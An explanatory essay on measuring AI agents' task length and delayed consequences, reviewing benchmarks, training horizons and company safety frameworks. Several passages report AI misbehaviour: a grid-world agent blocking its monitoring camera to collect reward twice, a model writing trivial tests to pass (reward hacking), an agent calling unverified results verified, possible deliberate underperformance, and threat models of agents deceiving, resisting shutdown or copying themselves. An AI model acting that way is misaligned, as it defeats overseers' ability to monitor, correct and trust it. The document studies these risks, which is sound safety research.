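Time horizons, action counts, runtimes and token totals don't measure anything that happens after a run ends. An agent can finish a two-minute job, pass every check its user makes, and still cause a problem that appears three weeks later. Some writers on AI safety worry most about agents that plan over long periods, partly because people can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

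### Three intervals after an action

An action's effects appear after the consequence delay, someone notices a mistake after the detection delay, and people can undo the effects only during the reversal window. They catch a mistake in time only if

*d* + *r* < *w*

where *d* is the detection delay, *r* is the time they need to respond once they have noticed, and *w* is the reversal window.

The table applies this condition to three invented cases. In the first, an agent deletes a live customer database, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. In the second, the agent writes billing code that will overcharge some customers when the next invoices go out in three weeks. In the third, it orders 600 cans of a drink instead of 60 from a supplier that ships the next day.

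| | Deleted database | Flaw in billing code | Order of 600 cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence delay | Seconds | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| Detection delay | 10 minutes | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| Response time | 2 hours | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| Reversal window | 30 days | 3 weeks | 1 day |
| Caught in time? | Yes | No | No |

The deleted database is the most alarming of the three mistakes, but it is the only one the company can undo. Restoring the last backup recovers everything except records added since then. Without a backup, the reversal window would be close to zero, and even instant detection would not help.

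The company can correct the billing code at any time, but it can't recall invoices that customers have already received. It can refund those customers, which compensates for the mistake but doesn't undo it. The cans arrive two days after the cancellation deadline. If the supplier accepted returns for two weeks, the company would catch that mistake in time to send them back.

If people wait for visible consequences, the detection delay is at least as long as the consequence delay. For the code and the cans, the reversal window has closed by then, so somebody has to find the mistake before it has any effect, for example by reviewing the code or reading the supplier's confirmation email.

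The condition also shows how often people need to check an agent's work. If they can undo an action for 24 hours, need four hours to undo it, and can see its effects only after six, their checks must be less than 14 hours apart. A company can give people more time to undo an action, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for a month.

### A vending machine with slow deliveries

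*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a simulated business where the results of simple decisions arrive late. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up wholesalers, orders stock by email, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Stock arrives a few days after the agent orders it. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

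The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth over five runs, at $2,218. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model did very badly in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, failed to keep track of orders or got stuck in a loop.

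In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent believed its orders had arrived before they had, and it told the second agent to stock the machine with products that weren't there. It had a tool that listed the stock in storage, so it could have checked whether they had arrived. It also misremembered the bankruptcy rule, thinking ten days without sales would end the business. It eventually declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

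A full context window probably doesn't explain these failures. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when a run went wrong and when the agent's history filled the window.

The benchmark is less sensitive to the opposite mistake, ordering too much, because the final score counts unsold stock at the wholesale price. In its most profitable run, Sonnet bought new stock when the machine ran low, although it still had products in storage. At one point it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, while selling six or seven a day. If it had ordered 600, it would have spent $1,170 on a three-month supply, but its score would have dropped only if it then ran short of cash for the daily fee or other products.

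The simulation also compresses time. Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. If an agent skips from one morning to the next, a three-day delivery may be only three actions away. *Vending-Bench* therefore tests whether an agent can keep track of pending orders but can't measure how long a real company would take to notice a bad order.

Later benchmarks extend the idea, with Vending-Bench 2 lasting a simulated year and *AutoVend* (2026) covering vending operations at several sites. *AutoVend* notes that most tests of agents in commerce end with a completed task or transaction, although a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. It also notes that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed, so some researchers trace gains and losses back to particular actions. Delayed effects make this tracing harder, since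 poor sales in June may result from an order in April.

### Errors that enter early

In a November 2026 study that also covers the renamed-account run, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the agents were answering research questions. For each run, an annotator read the whole log and marked both the earliest error that led to the failure and the symptom, defined as the step where the agents gave their faulty final output or the run ended.

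In the 88 question-answering runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between error and symptom was 67% of the run. Many of these runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, although the longest was 126. The median gap was five steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations. *Failure as a Process* (2026) also found early errors and much later symptoms in 1,794 coding-agent runs.

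The gap is long partly because a symptom is defined as appearing in the final output. An error that enters early will almost always be far from that point, even if a person reading the log would have spotted it at once. In 16 of the 29 runs by Magentic-One, one of the six systems, a model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

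In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

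Detecting an error quickly is of little use if the response leaves it in place. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so they soon got stuck again.

These shares don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that noticed the contradiction and corrected its belief would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample.

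Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude do the annotation, with a separate instance for each run, and did not measure how well people would agree with it. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude placed the error earlier in 37 of the 88 and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the earliest error and the decisive one can be separate steps.

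The researchers also judged from the logs what might have prevented the failures, without rerunning the agents to test any safeguards. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop. An independent judge who read the evidence the agent neglected could have caught the error in 74% of runs.

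The study can't show how long agents' mistakes take to cause damage in the world. In 92 of the runs, no action involved a shared or outside system.

### Agents that plan for distant results

The delays described so far came from accidents, but an agent could also choose actions for their much later effects. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists long-term planning as one of four characteristics that make a system more agentic, and defines it as making decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal, or making predictions far ahead. The other three are working out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a person in between, and acting as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.

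This kind of agency differs from running for a long time. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but act only within the factory and affect only the product they make. The researchers are more concerned about systems that pursue goals in open-ended settings, and expect some of the resulting harms to be delayed, widespread and borne by people nobody had considered.

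Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, that agents which plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. An agent pursuing a goal a year away is more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off or changes its instructions first. This incentive is much weaker for an agent whose goal is due in the next minute.

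Cohen and colleagues also think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building such agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

The three intervals help explain why testing would be difficult. A week-long test can't show the results of a year-long plan, so evaluators would have to recognise the plan from its first steps, which might look harmless. If the plan later removed people's ability to intervene, the reversal window would close then, perhaps long before the main harm appeared.

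The argument depends on whether an agent chooses its actions for their distant results. Completing a long task doesn't establish that, because an agent might just take whichever step looks sensible at the time. Regulators would also find it hard to observe an agent's planning horizon. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes rules based on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously, which a regulator could at least look for in a log.

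### How far ahead training looks

One reason an agent might care about distant results is that its training rewarded them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that maximise a total such as

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the current action, *r*₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts for half as much as one now. If γ is 0, only the current action's reward counts.

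Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose setting γ to 0, which gives training an effective horizon of one step. Such an agent would normally be too short-sighted for long tasks. To make up for this, an overseer also scores each action by how useful it looks for the future, and the agent learns to maximise

*r*₀ + *a*₀

where *a*₀ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must give the score without seeing how the action turned out. The agent can then learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer understands why each step is a good idea.

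*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, was designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through several actions that only work together. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, so its code passed without solving the real problem. With *MONA*, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

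The cheating took only two steps, so an agent can benefit from planning ahead even in a short task. In a longer experiment in a simple grid world, the agent was supposed to earn a reward by moving one block. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera that monitored it and then collect the reward twice.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. This removes one source of the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and the method can't prevent one-step cheating such as flattery. The agent might also pick up undesirable aims in other parts of its training. And since it learns only plans that the overseer can follow, it may miss some very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, whose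 risks they considered limited.

A short training horizon doesn't shorten the consequence delay. If an agent trained with *MONA* ordered 600 cans instead of 60, the overseer would score the order straight away, but the cans would still arrive three days later. The company would avoid such a mistake only if the agent had already learned from the overseer's scores to get quantities right.

Ajeya Cotra used a similar term, "effective horizon length", for something else in a 2020 forecast of the computing power needed to train an AI that would transform society. As Epoch AI explains it, this is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system makes it better or worse. In simplified form, the forecast calculates

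training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the computation for each second of the model's experience, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *N* is the number of data points. If developers can judge a change from one second of experience, *H* is 1. If they need to see the outcome of a 30-day project, *H* is about 2.6 million, and training takes 2.6 million times as much computation for the same *F* and *N*.

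Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons because nobody knew which would apply. In one version, based on the amount of information in the human genome, a single data point covered several years. Later events haven't settled the question. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow. Faster growth makes long horizons feasible sooner, but it isn't evidence of which horizon was right.

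Cotra's measure depends on how soon useful feedback arrives, which may be well before a task ends. Developers can shorten the wait for feedback by grading intermediate steps, as the overseer does in *MONA*. This is difficult when nobody can tell whether a step was good until much later, as with the choice of a research direction.

Slow or unclear feedback may help explain why models lag on judgement. In the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models did badly at designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

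These tests don't isolate the effect of delay. METR's staff can grade an evaluation design as soon as they have read it, and waiting longer doesn't make a philosophical argument easier to score. Both tasks may be hard mainly because people can't state precisely what a good answer looks like. To measure the effect of delay, researchers could train models on the same task with the same feedback, varying only whether the feedback comes immediately or much later.

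### Immediate harms and unknown delays

Consequence delay is a poor guide to danger when harm is immediate. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger does the damage within seconds, yet this mistake would seem less serious than a surplus of canned drinks if the two were ranked by consequence delay. The severity of the harm and how long it can be reversed matter more here.

The delay is also hard to know in advance. The flaw in the billing code might be noticed with the first invoice, or affect so few customers that nobody notices it for years. Many actions also have a series of effects. An overcharged customer might complain, then leave, then warn others, and whoever measures the delay has to decide which of these counts as the consequence.

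Records of past mistakes tend to make detection look faster than it is, because they include only the mistakes that people found. Suppose an agent introduces ten flaws into a program on January 1. By June 1, the developers have found six of them, after an average of two months. The other four have gone unnoticed for five months, so the average detection delay for all ten is at least 3.2 months. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that Ord applied to agents' success rates, can correct this underestimate, but only if the developers know that the remaining flaws exist.

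A short task can have effects much later, even if the agent doesn't plan far ahead. An agent might spend two minutes renewing a website's security certificate and enter the wrong date for the next renewal, so the site stops working a year later. Chan and colleagues mention algorithms that shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. Each recommendation takes a fraction of a second, but the change in a user's interests might take months. Rules that apply only to long tasks wouldn't cover either case.

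## Where the measures disagree

A task can be the longest in a group by one measure and the shortest by another. The table compares six tasks using illustrative values that give only orders of magnitude.

Each sum is an invoice total that takes a person 30 seconds and goes out to a customer the next day. The agent watching the training run checks it every four hours. The command deletes a live database that has no backup. The model writes the proof without any tools. The shop's values loosely follow the original Vending-Bench, which used about 25 million tokens per run, according to The Decoder. The last three rows assume that the agent makes a mistake, except in the second column, where they assume that the training run crashes.

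| Measure | 1,000 independent sums | Week of watching a training run | Debugging a coupled system | One irreversible command | Hard proof in one pass | Simulated year of a small shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 8 hours | 1 hour of attention | 10 hours | 10 seconds | 1 working month | 10 hours |
| Minimum action count | 1 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Dependency depth | 1 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 100 | 400 |
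| Wall-clock runtime | 10 seconds | 1 week | 1 hour | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Active time | 10 seconds | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Tokens | 5,000 | 200,000 | 5 million | 5,000 | 200,000 | 25 million |
| Consequence delay | 1 day | Seconds | 1 week | Seconds | Months | 3 simulated days |
| Detection delay | 1 week | Up to 4 hours | 2 weeks | 10 minutes | Months | 1 simulated week |
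| Reversal window | 1 day | None for lost computing time | 1 week | None | Until others build on it | 1 simulated day |

The proof is the longest task in human time, the training run in elapsed time, and the shop in actions, active time and tokens.

For the sums, the largest gap is between a person's eight hours and the agent's ten seconds, a factor of nearly 3,000. METR's rule for work that splits easily would remove most of this gap by counting the sums as a 30-second task done 1,000 times. For the training run, runtime is about 250 times active time.

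A proof that would take a person a month and has 100 dependent steps can still count as one action, because an action count leaves out steps of reasoning. Deleting a database also takes one action. The deletion is short on every measure of work, but it can't be undone.

The simulated shop in Vending-Bench 2 runs for a year of simulated time but ten hours of real time, which is the largest disagreement among its measures. It also takes far more turns than most benchmarks. A slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 75 for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

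The measures of work agree best on the debugging task, because each fix has to wait for the result of the last and no single script can do the whole job. They differ mainly because the agent works about ten times as fast as a person.

### Human time and expected tool calls

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) estimate two separate properties of each task, the time a person would need and the number of tool calls an agent should need to solve it correctly. Their benchmark has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths.

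In a pilot, the relationship between the estimates of human time and tool calls varied by domain. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that would take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. One likely reason is that an agent can read a whole report in one call, whereas changing code requires repeated editing and testing.

The researchers then ran ten open models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, three times per task with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs in total. The table gives the average scores with the simpler scaffold. A score of 1 means the agent completed every part of the task.

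| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software tasks were the easiest of the three types at the shortest length and the hardest at the longest, while scores on document tasks barely changed with length. The effect of domain also varied between models. On tasks of more than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B passed 68% of web research tasks and 12% of software tasks, whereas GLM-4.5 Air passed 50% of web research tasks and 77% of software tasks.

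Khanal and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that human time and the complexity an agent faces are "orthogonal" for document tasks. The flat scores measure success, not workload. The paper gives call counts only from the pilot and does not report how calls correlate with human time across the 396 tasks. The human times are also estimates, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample.

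A token limit may have exaggerated the drop on software tasks. The scaffold allowed each run 120,000 input tokens. If that total counted the history re-sent with each call, and each call added 1,000 tokens, an agent would reach the limit after 16 calls. That is about as many as a long software task needs and at least twice as many as a document task needs. The limit can't explain the whole drop, because the four strongest models still passed 75% to 82% of the software tasks that would take a person over half an hour.

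### Correlations in other agent data

Several other studies recorded two or more measures on the same tasks or runs.

In *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six experienced terminal users and an agent did the same 84 tasks in 15 text-based programs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the token use of eight models, each run four times on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, with experts' estimates of human time. *AgentTime* (2026) compares the number of events in a run's log with its runtime. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives the median steps and runtime of seven recent models on coding tasks.

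| Measures compared | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human keystrokes and agent keystrokes | 84 terminal tasks | 0.77 (Spearman) |
| Human time and the agent's reasoning tokens | 84 terminal tasks | 0.62 (Spearman) |
| Estimated human time and agent tokens | 500 coding tasks | 0.32 (Kendall) |
| Logged events and runtime, Claude Code | 200 runs | 0.91 (Pearson, on logarithms) |
| Logged events and runtime, Codex | 200 runs | 0.52 (Pearson, on logarithms) |
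| Median steps and median runtime across models | 7 models, 100 coding tasks | 0.1 (Spearman, calculated from the medians) |

The coefficients use different scales. A Kendall coefficient of 0.32 typically corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of 0.45 to 0.5, so the third row is closer to the second than it looks.

The terminal tasks may show such strong agreement because the agent had to use the programs the way a person does, with single keystrokes and no scripts. The tasks were also short, taking a person about a minute each. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between human time and reasoning tokens is wide, from 0.20 to 0.75. The correlation between people's success rates and the agent's was weaker, at 0.35, with an interval that includes zero.

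In the coding data, tasks that take people longer use more tokens on average, but individual tasks often break the pattern. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

The SWE-bench result seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the computing an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a person takes. The range of task lengths probably explains much of the difference. Nearly all of the SWE-bench tasks take a person under four hours and fall into three broad time bands, so a fivefold difference in tokens between two tasks of similar length can hide the trend. The same difference would matter much less in a set of tasks that ranged from one minute to 20 hours.

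The relationship between steps and runtime is even weaker across models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and 36 minutes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 166 steps and 40 minutes. That is about a minute per step for Astra and 14 seconds for Gemini. Qwen 3.8 Max took fewer steps than Gemini but needed 100 minutes. Runtime can therefore be almost the same even when step counts differ fivefold, though seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

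### Why the measures diverge

Some tools do much more per action than others. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and desktop tasks, tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without permission to send several actions in one step. The model averaged 190 tool calls in 190 steps when it had to send them singly, and 482 calls in 103 steps when it could batch them. Batching reduced output tokens by only 14%.

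Giving agents more powerful tools can reverse the correlation between tool calls and success. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on consumer products, success rose with the number of tool calls when each action was a separate call (*r* = 0.57). When models could bundle calls into a block of code, success fell slightly as calls rose (*r* = −0.36), because a model could do more work with fewer calls.

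Scaffolds also differ in what they log as a step. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), where agents carried out follow-up research on 15 scientific papers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median runtime (19.5 hours) but the fewest recorded steps (261). Kimi-K3 recorded 4,409 steps, about 17 times as many, partly because its scaffold counts them differently.

Waiting adds runtime without adding work. About 14% of the agents' actions in *OSWorld 2.0* were waits, and the scaffold also paused for three seconds after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 single actions per task, so those pauses alone added an average of 16 minutes per task.

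Parallel work has the opposite effect. If ten agents each spend an hour on a separate bug, the elapsed time is one hour, but the active time is ten agent-hours and token use is ten times that of one agent. When the pieces depend on one another, adding agents can increase token use while saving hardly any time, as Mieczkowski and colleagues found with teams on serial jobs.

What is hard for people also differs from what is hard for models. Agents usually finish METR's software tasks faster than people do, but people were faster on the 153 everyday web tasks in *ClawBench* (2026). The human median was 266 seconds, compared with 593 seconds and 61 tool calls for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two generated similar numbers of web requests, with medians of 777 and 710, so the agent's extra time doesn't seem to come from more activity on the websites.

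Because people and agents have different skills, the time a task takes a person is a better guide to how many steps an agent takes than to whether it succeeds. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took more steps on tasks that would take people longer. They used 301 to 450 steps on 19% of the tasks that would take a person under half an hour, and on 43% of those that would take over two hours. But only 11% of the tasks under half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. One task included a pop-up window that kept moving. A person can close it easily, but an agent works from a screenshot and clicks where the window used to be.

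Finally, some effects of an agent's actions continue after the run ends. One agent in the same benchmark uploaded a code repository without noticing that a file in it contained a secret key. The upload added very little to the run's steps, tokens or runtime, and those figures would be the same even if the key stayed exposed for a year.

### Which measures can stand in for each other

Within one domain, human time can stand in for an agent's steps or tokens when the groups of tasks being compared differ widely in length and the model and scaffold stay the same. It is a poor guide to how many steps or tokens a single task will take. Even when one model repeats the same coding task four times, the run with the most tokens typically uses about twice as many as the run with the fewest.

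The number of steps can stand in for runtime with some scaffolds. In Claude Code, the correlation is 0.91, so event counts account for about 83% of the variation in runtime on a logarithmic scale, which is good enough for rough planning. In Codex, they account for only 27%. It is therefore worth checking the relationship on logs from one's own setup before substituting one measure for the other.

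Steps can't replace runtime in comparisons between models, and tool calls can't replace steps once agents can batch actions or write scripts. Tokens and runtime also can't safely replace each other when the scaffold changes. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports that, on a set of maths problems, one model used 24.6% fewer output tokens but took 49.6% longer in an agent scaffold than when it answered directly. In *WebPageBench* (2026), the scaffold that finished web tasks fastest was also the most expensive, because it took so many steps.

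Human time can't replace dependency depth, even within one domain. Ten hours of debugging may be one long chain of dependent steps or 20 unrelated half-hour fixes. Measures of the run can't replace the consequence delay, the detection delay or the reversal window either. An agent might need the same ten minutes, 20 actions and million tokens to change the colour of a button as to change how a program calculates tax. The wrong colour would be visible as soon as somebody opened the page, while the wrong tax might not be noticed until the end of the year.

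## Which measures safety frameworks and evaluators use

Companies that build leading models publish safety frameworks naming the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Task length matters most in the parts about AI research, because a model that can carry out long research projects could speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic and METR both relied on human completion time at first, but in 2026 they turned to measuring how fast AI is actually improving.

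### Anthropic: from hours to the pace of progress

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Whether a model reached the checkpoint depended on the success rate required. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is five hours and 20 minutes, near the middle of that range. If the model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it was about an hour, which is below the range.

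The threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in effect since July 8) no longer mentions hours. Models can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with the pace without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

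Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to nine times as much computing power. At double the rate, a year's progress would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, rather than 18. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

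The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level. Anthropic now lists the precautions it plans to take itself, such as using AI to analyse logs of all critical development work. It also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them alone. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, a role the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint once played.

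### OpenAI: a fifth of the time

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability, including AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it leads to a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this time, which is how long a company takes to produce a better model, not how long an agent runs.

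The second route would confirm the danger late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have gone through about four generations by then, or a year and a half of progress at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's a twofold one, so a research programme could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from OpenAI's.

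OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, as a research category, meaning an area it studies without setting thresholds. The first version of its framework, from 2023, set thresholds for model autonomy. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

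### Google DeepMind and the EU

Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research resemble Anthropic's. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches one threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The framework also has levels for models that reason and act covertly well enough to undermine human control. None of these thresholds specifies a task length.

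The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to naming long-horizon ability directly. Its safety chapter lists operating autonomously and long-horizon planning as separate capabilities that companies should consider when looking for sources of serious risk. The code doesn't define how long a horizon has to be, and it leaves companies to set their own measurable risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has tiers for loss of control, as well as for cyber offence, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

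### A short horizon as a safety argument

METR has used time horizons to argue that particular models were too weak to be very dangerous. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR considered three threats: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, AI copying itself and evading shutdown, and AI misleading evaluators and sabotaging later safety work. METR judged all three unlikely, partly because GPT-5's time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes was short compared with the projects they would require.

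METR's formula shows how the argument works and how it weakens as horizons grow. The table uses the same slope as the earlier examples (β = 0.86) and a hypothetical plan that works only if three independent 40-hour projects all succeed.

| 50% horizon | Chance of completing one project | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | 8% | 0.05% |
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 26% | 2% |
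| 27 hours (best public models, November 2026) | 42% | 7% |

An agent that could retry, or run as many copies, would have better odds than these.

The argument also fails if the measured horizon is too low, which might happen if a model deliberately underperforms. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two precautions against this kind of error. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

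A safety case depends on the upper end of the confidence interval, because the aim is to rule out a dangerous level of ability. On the updated task suite, the upper end was eight hours for GPT-5 and 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By May 2026, when METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, it could no longer use that suite to rule out a horizon of several working days.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt work once an independent body finds that a model's 50% horizon has passed two months, or 334 hours at 167 working hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 334 takes about 3.6 doublings, so at the latest doubling rate models would get there around the end of 2027.

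This threshold would be hard to test. At six human attempts per task, timing people on a single two-month task would take roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year for one person. Estimating the times would take less work, but an error of a factor of two would move the halt by one doubling of task length.

METR had begun to broaden its approach before its suite ran out of long tasks. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to regularly assess whole companies instead of single models, using capability tests, real-world evidence and information from the companies.

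### Measuring the acceleration directly

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had also begun to "saturate", so they no longer registered improvements. The company still believed AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before.

Surveying staff is an unreliable alternative. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of models. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the survey. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

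From August 12 to October 29, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

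The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares estimates of how many times faster models are improving than before. The last row is from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Evidence | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
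| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private Risk Report | 1.97 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that this reading doesn't hold once internal models are included. Without the internal models, an outside evaluator would have had trouble seeing the change.

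METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. By contrast, anyone with the tasks and enough money can repeat a time horizon measurement on a public model.

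Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is disputed. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and argues that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

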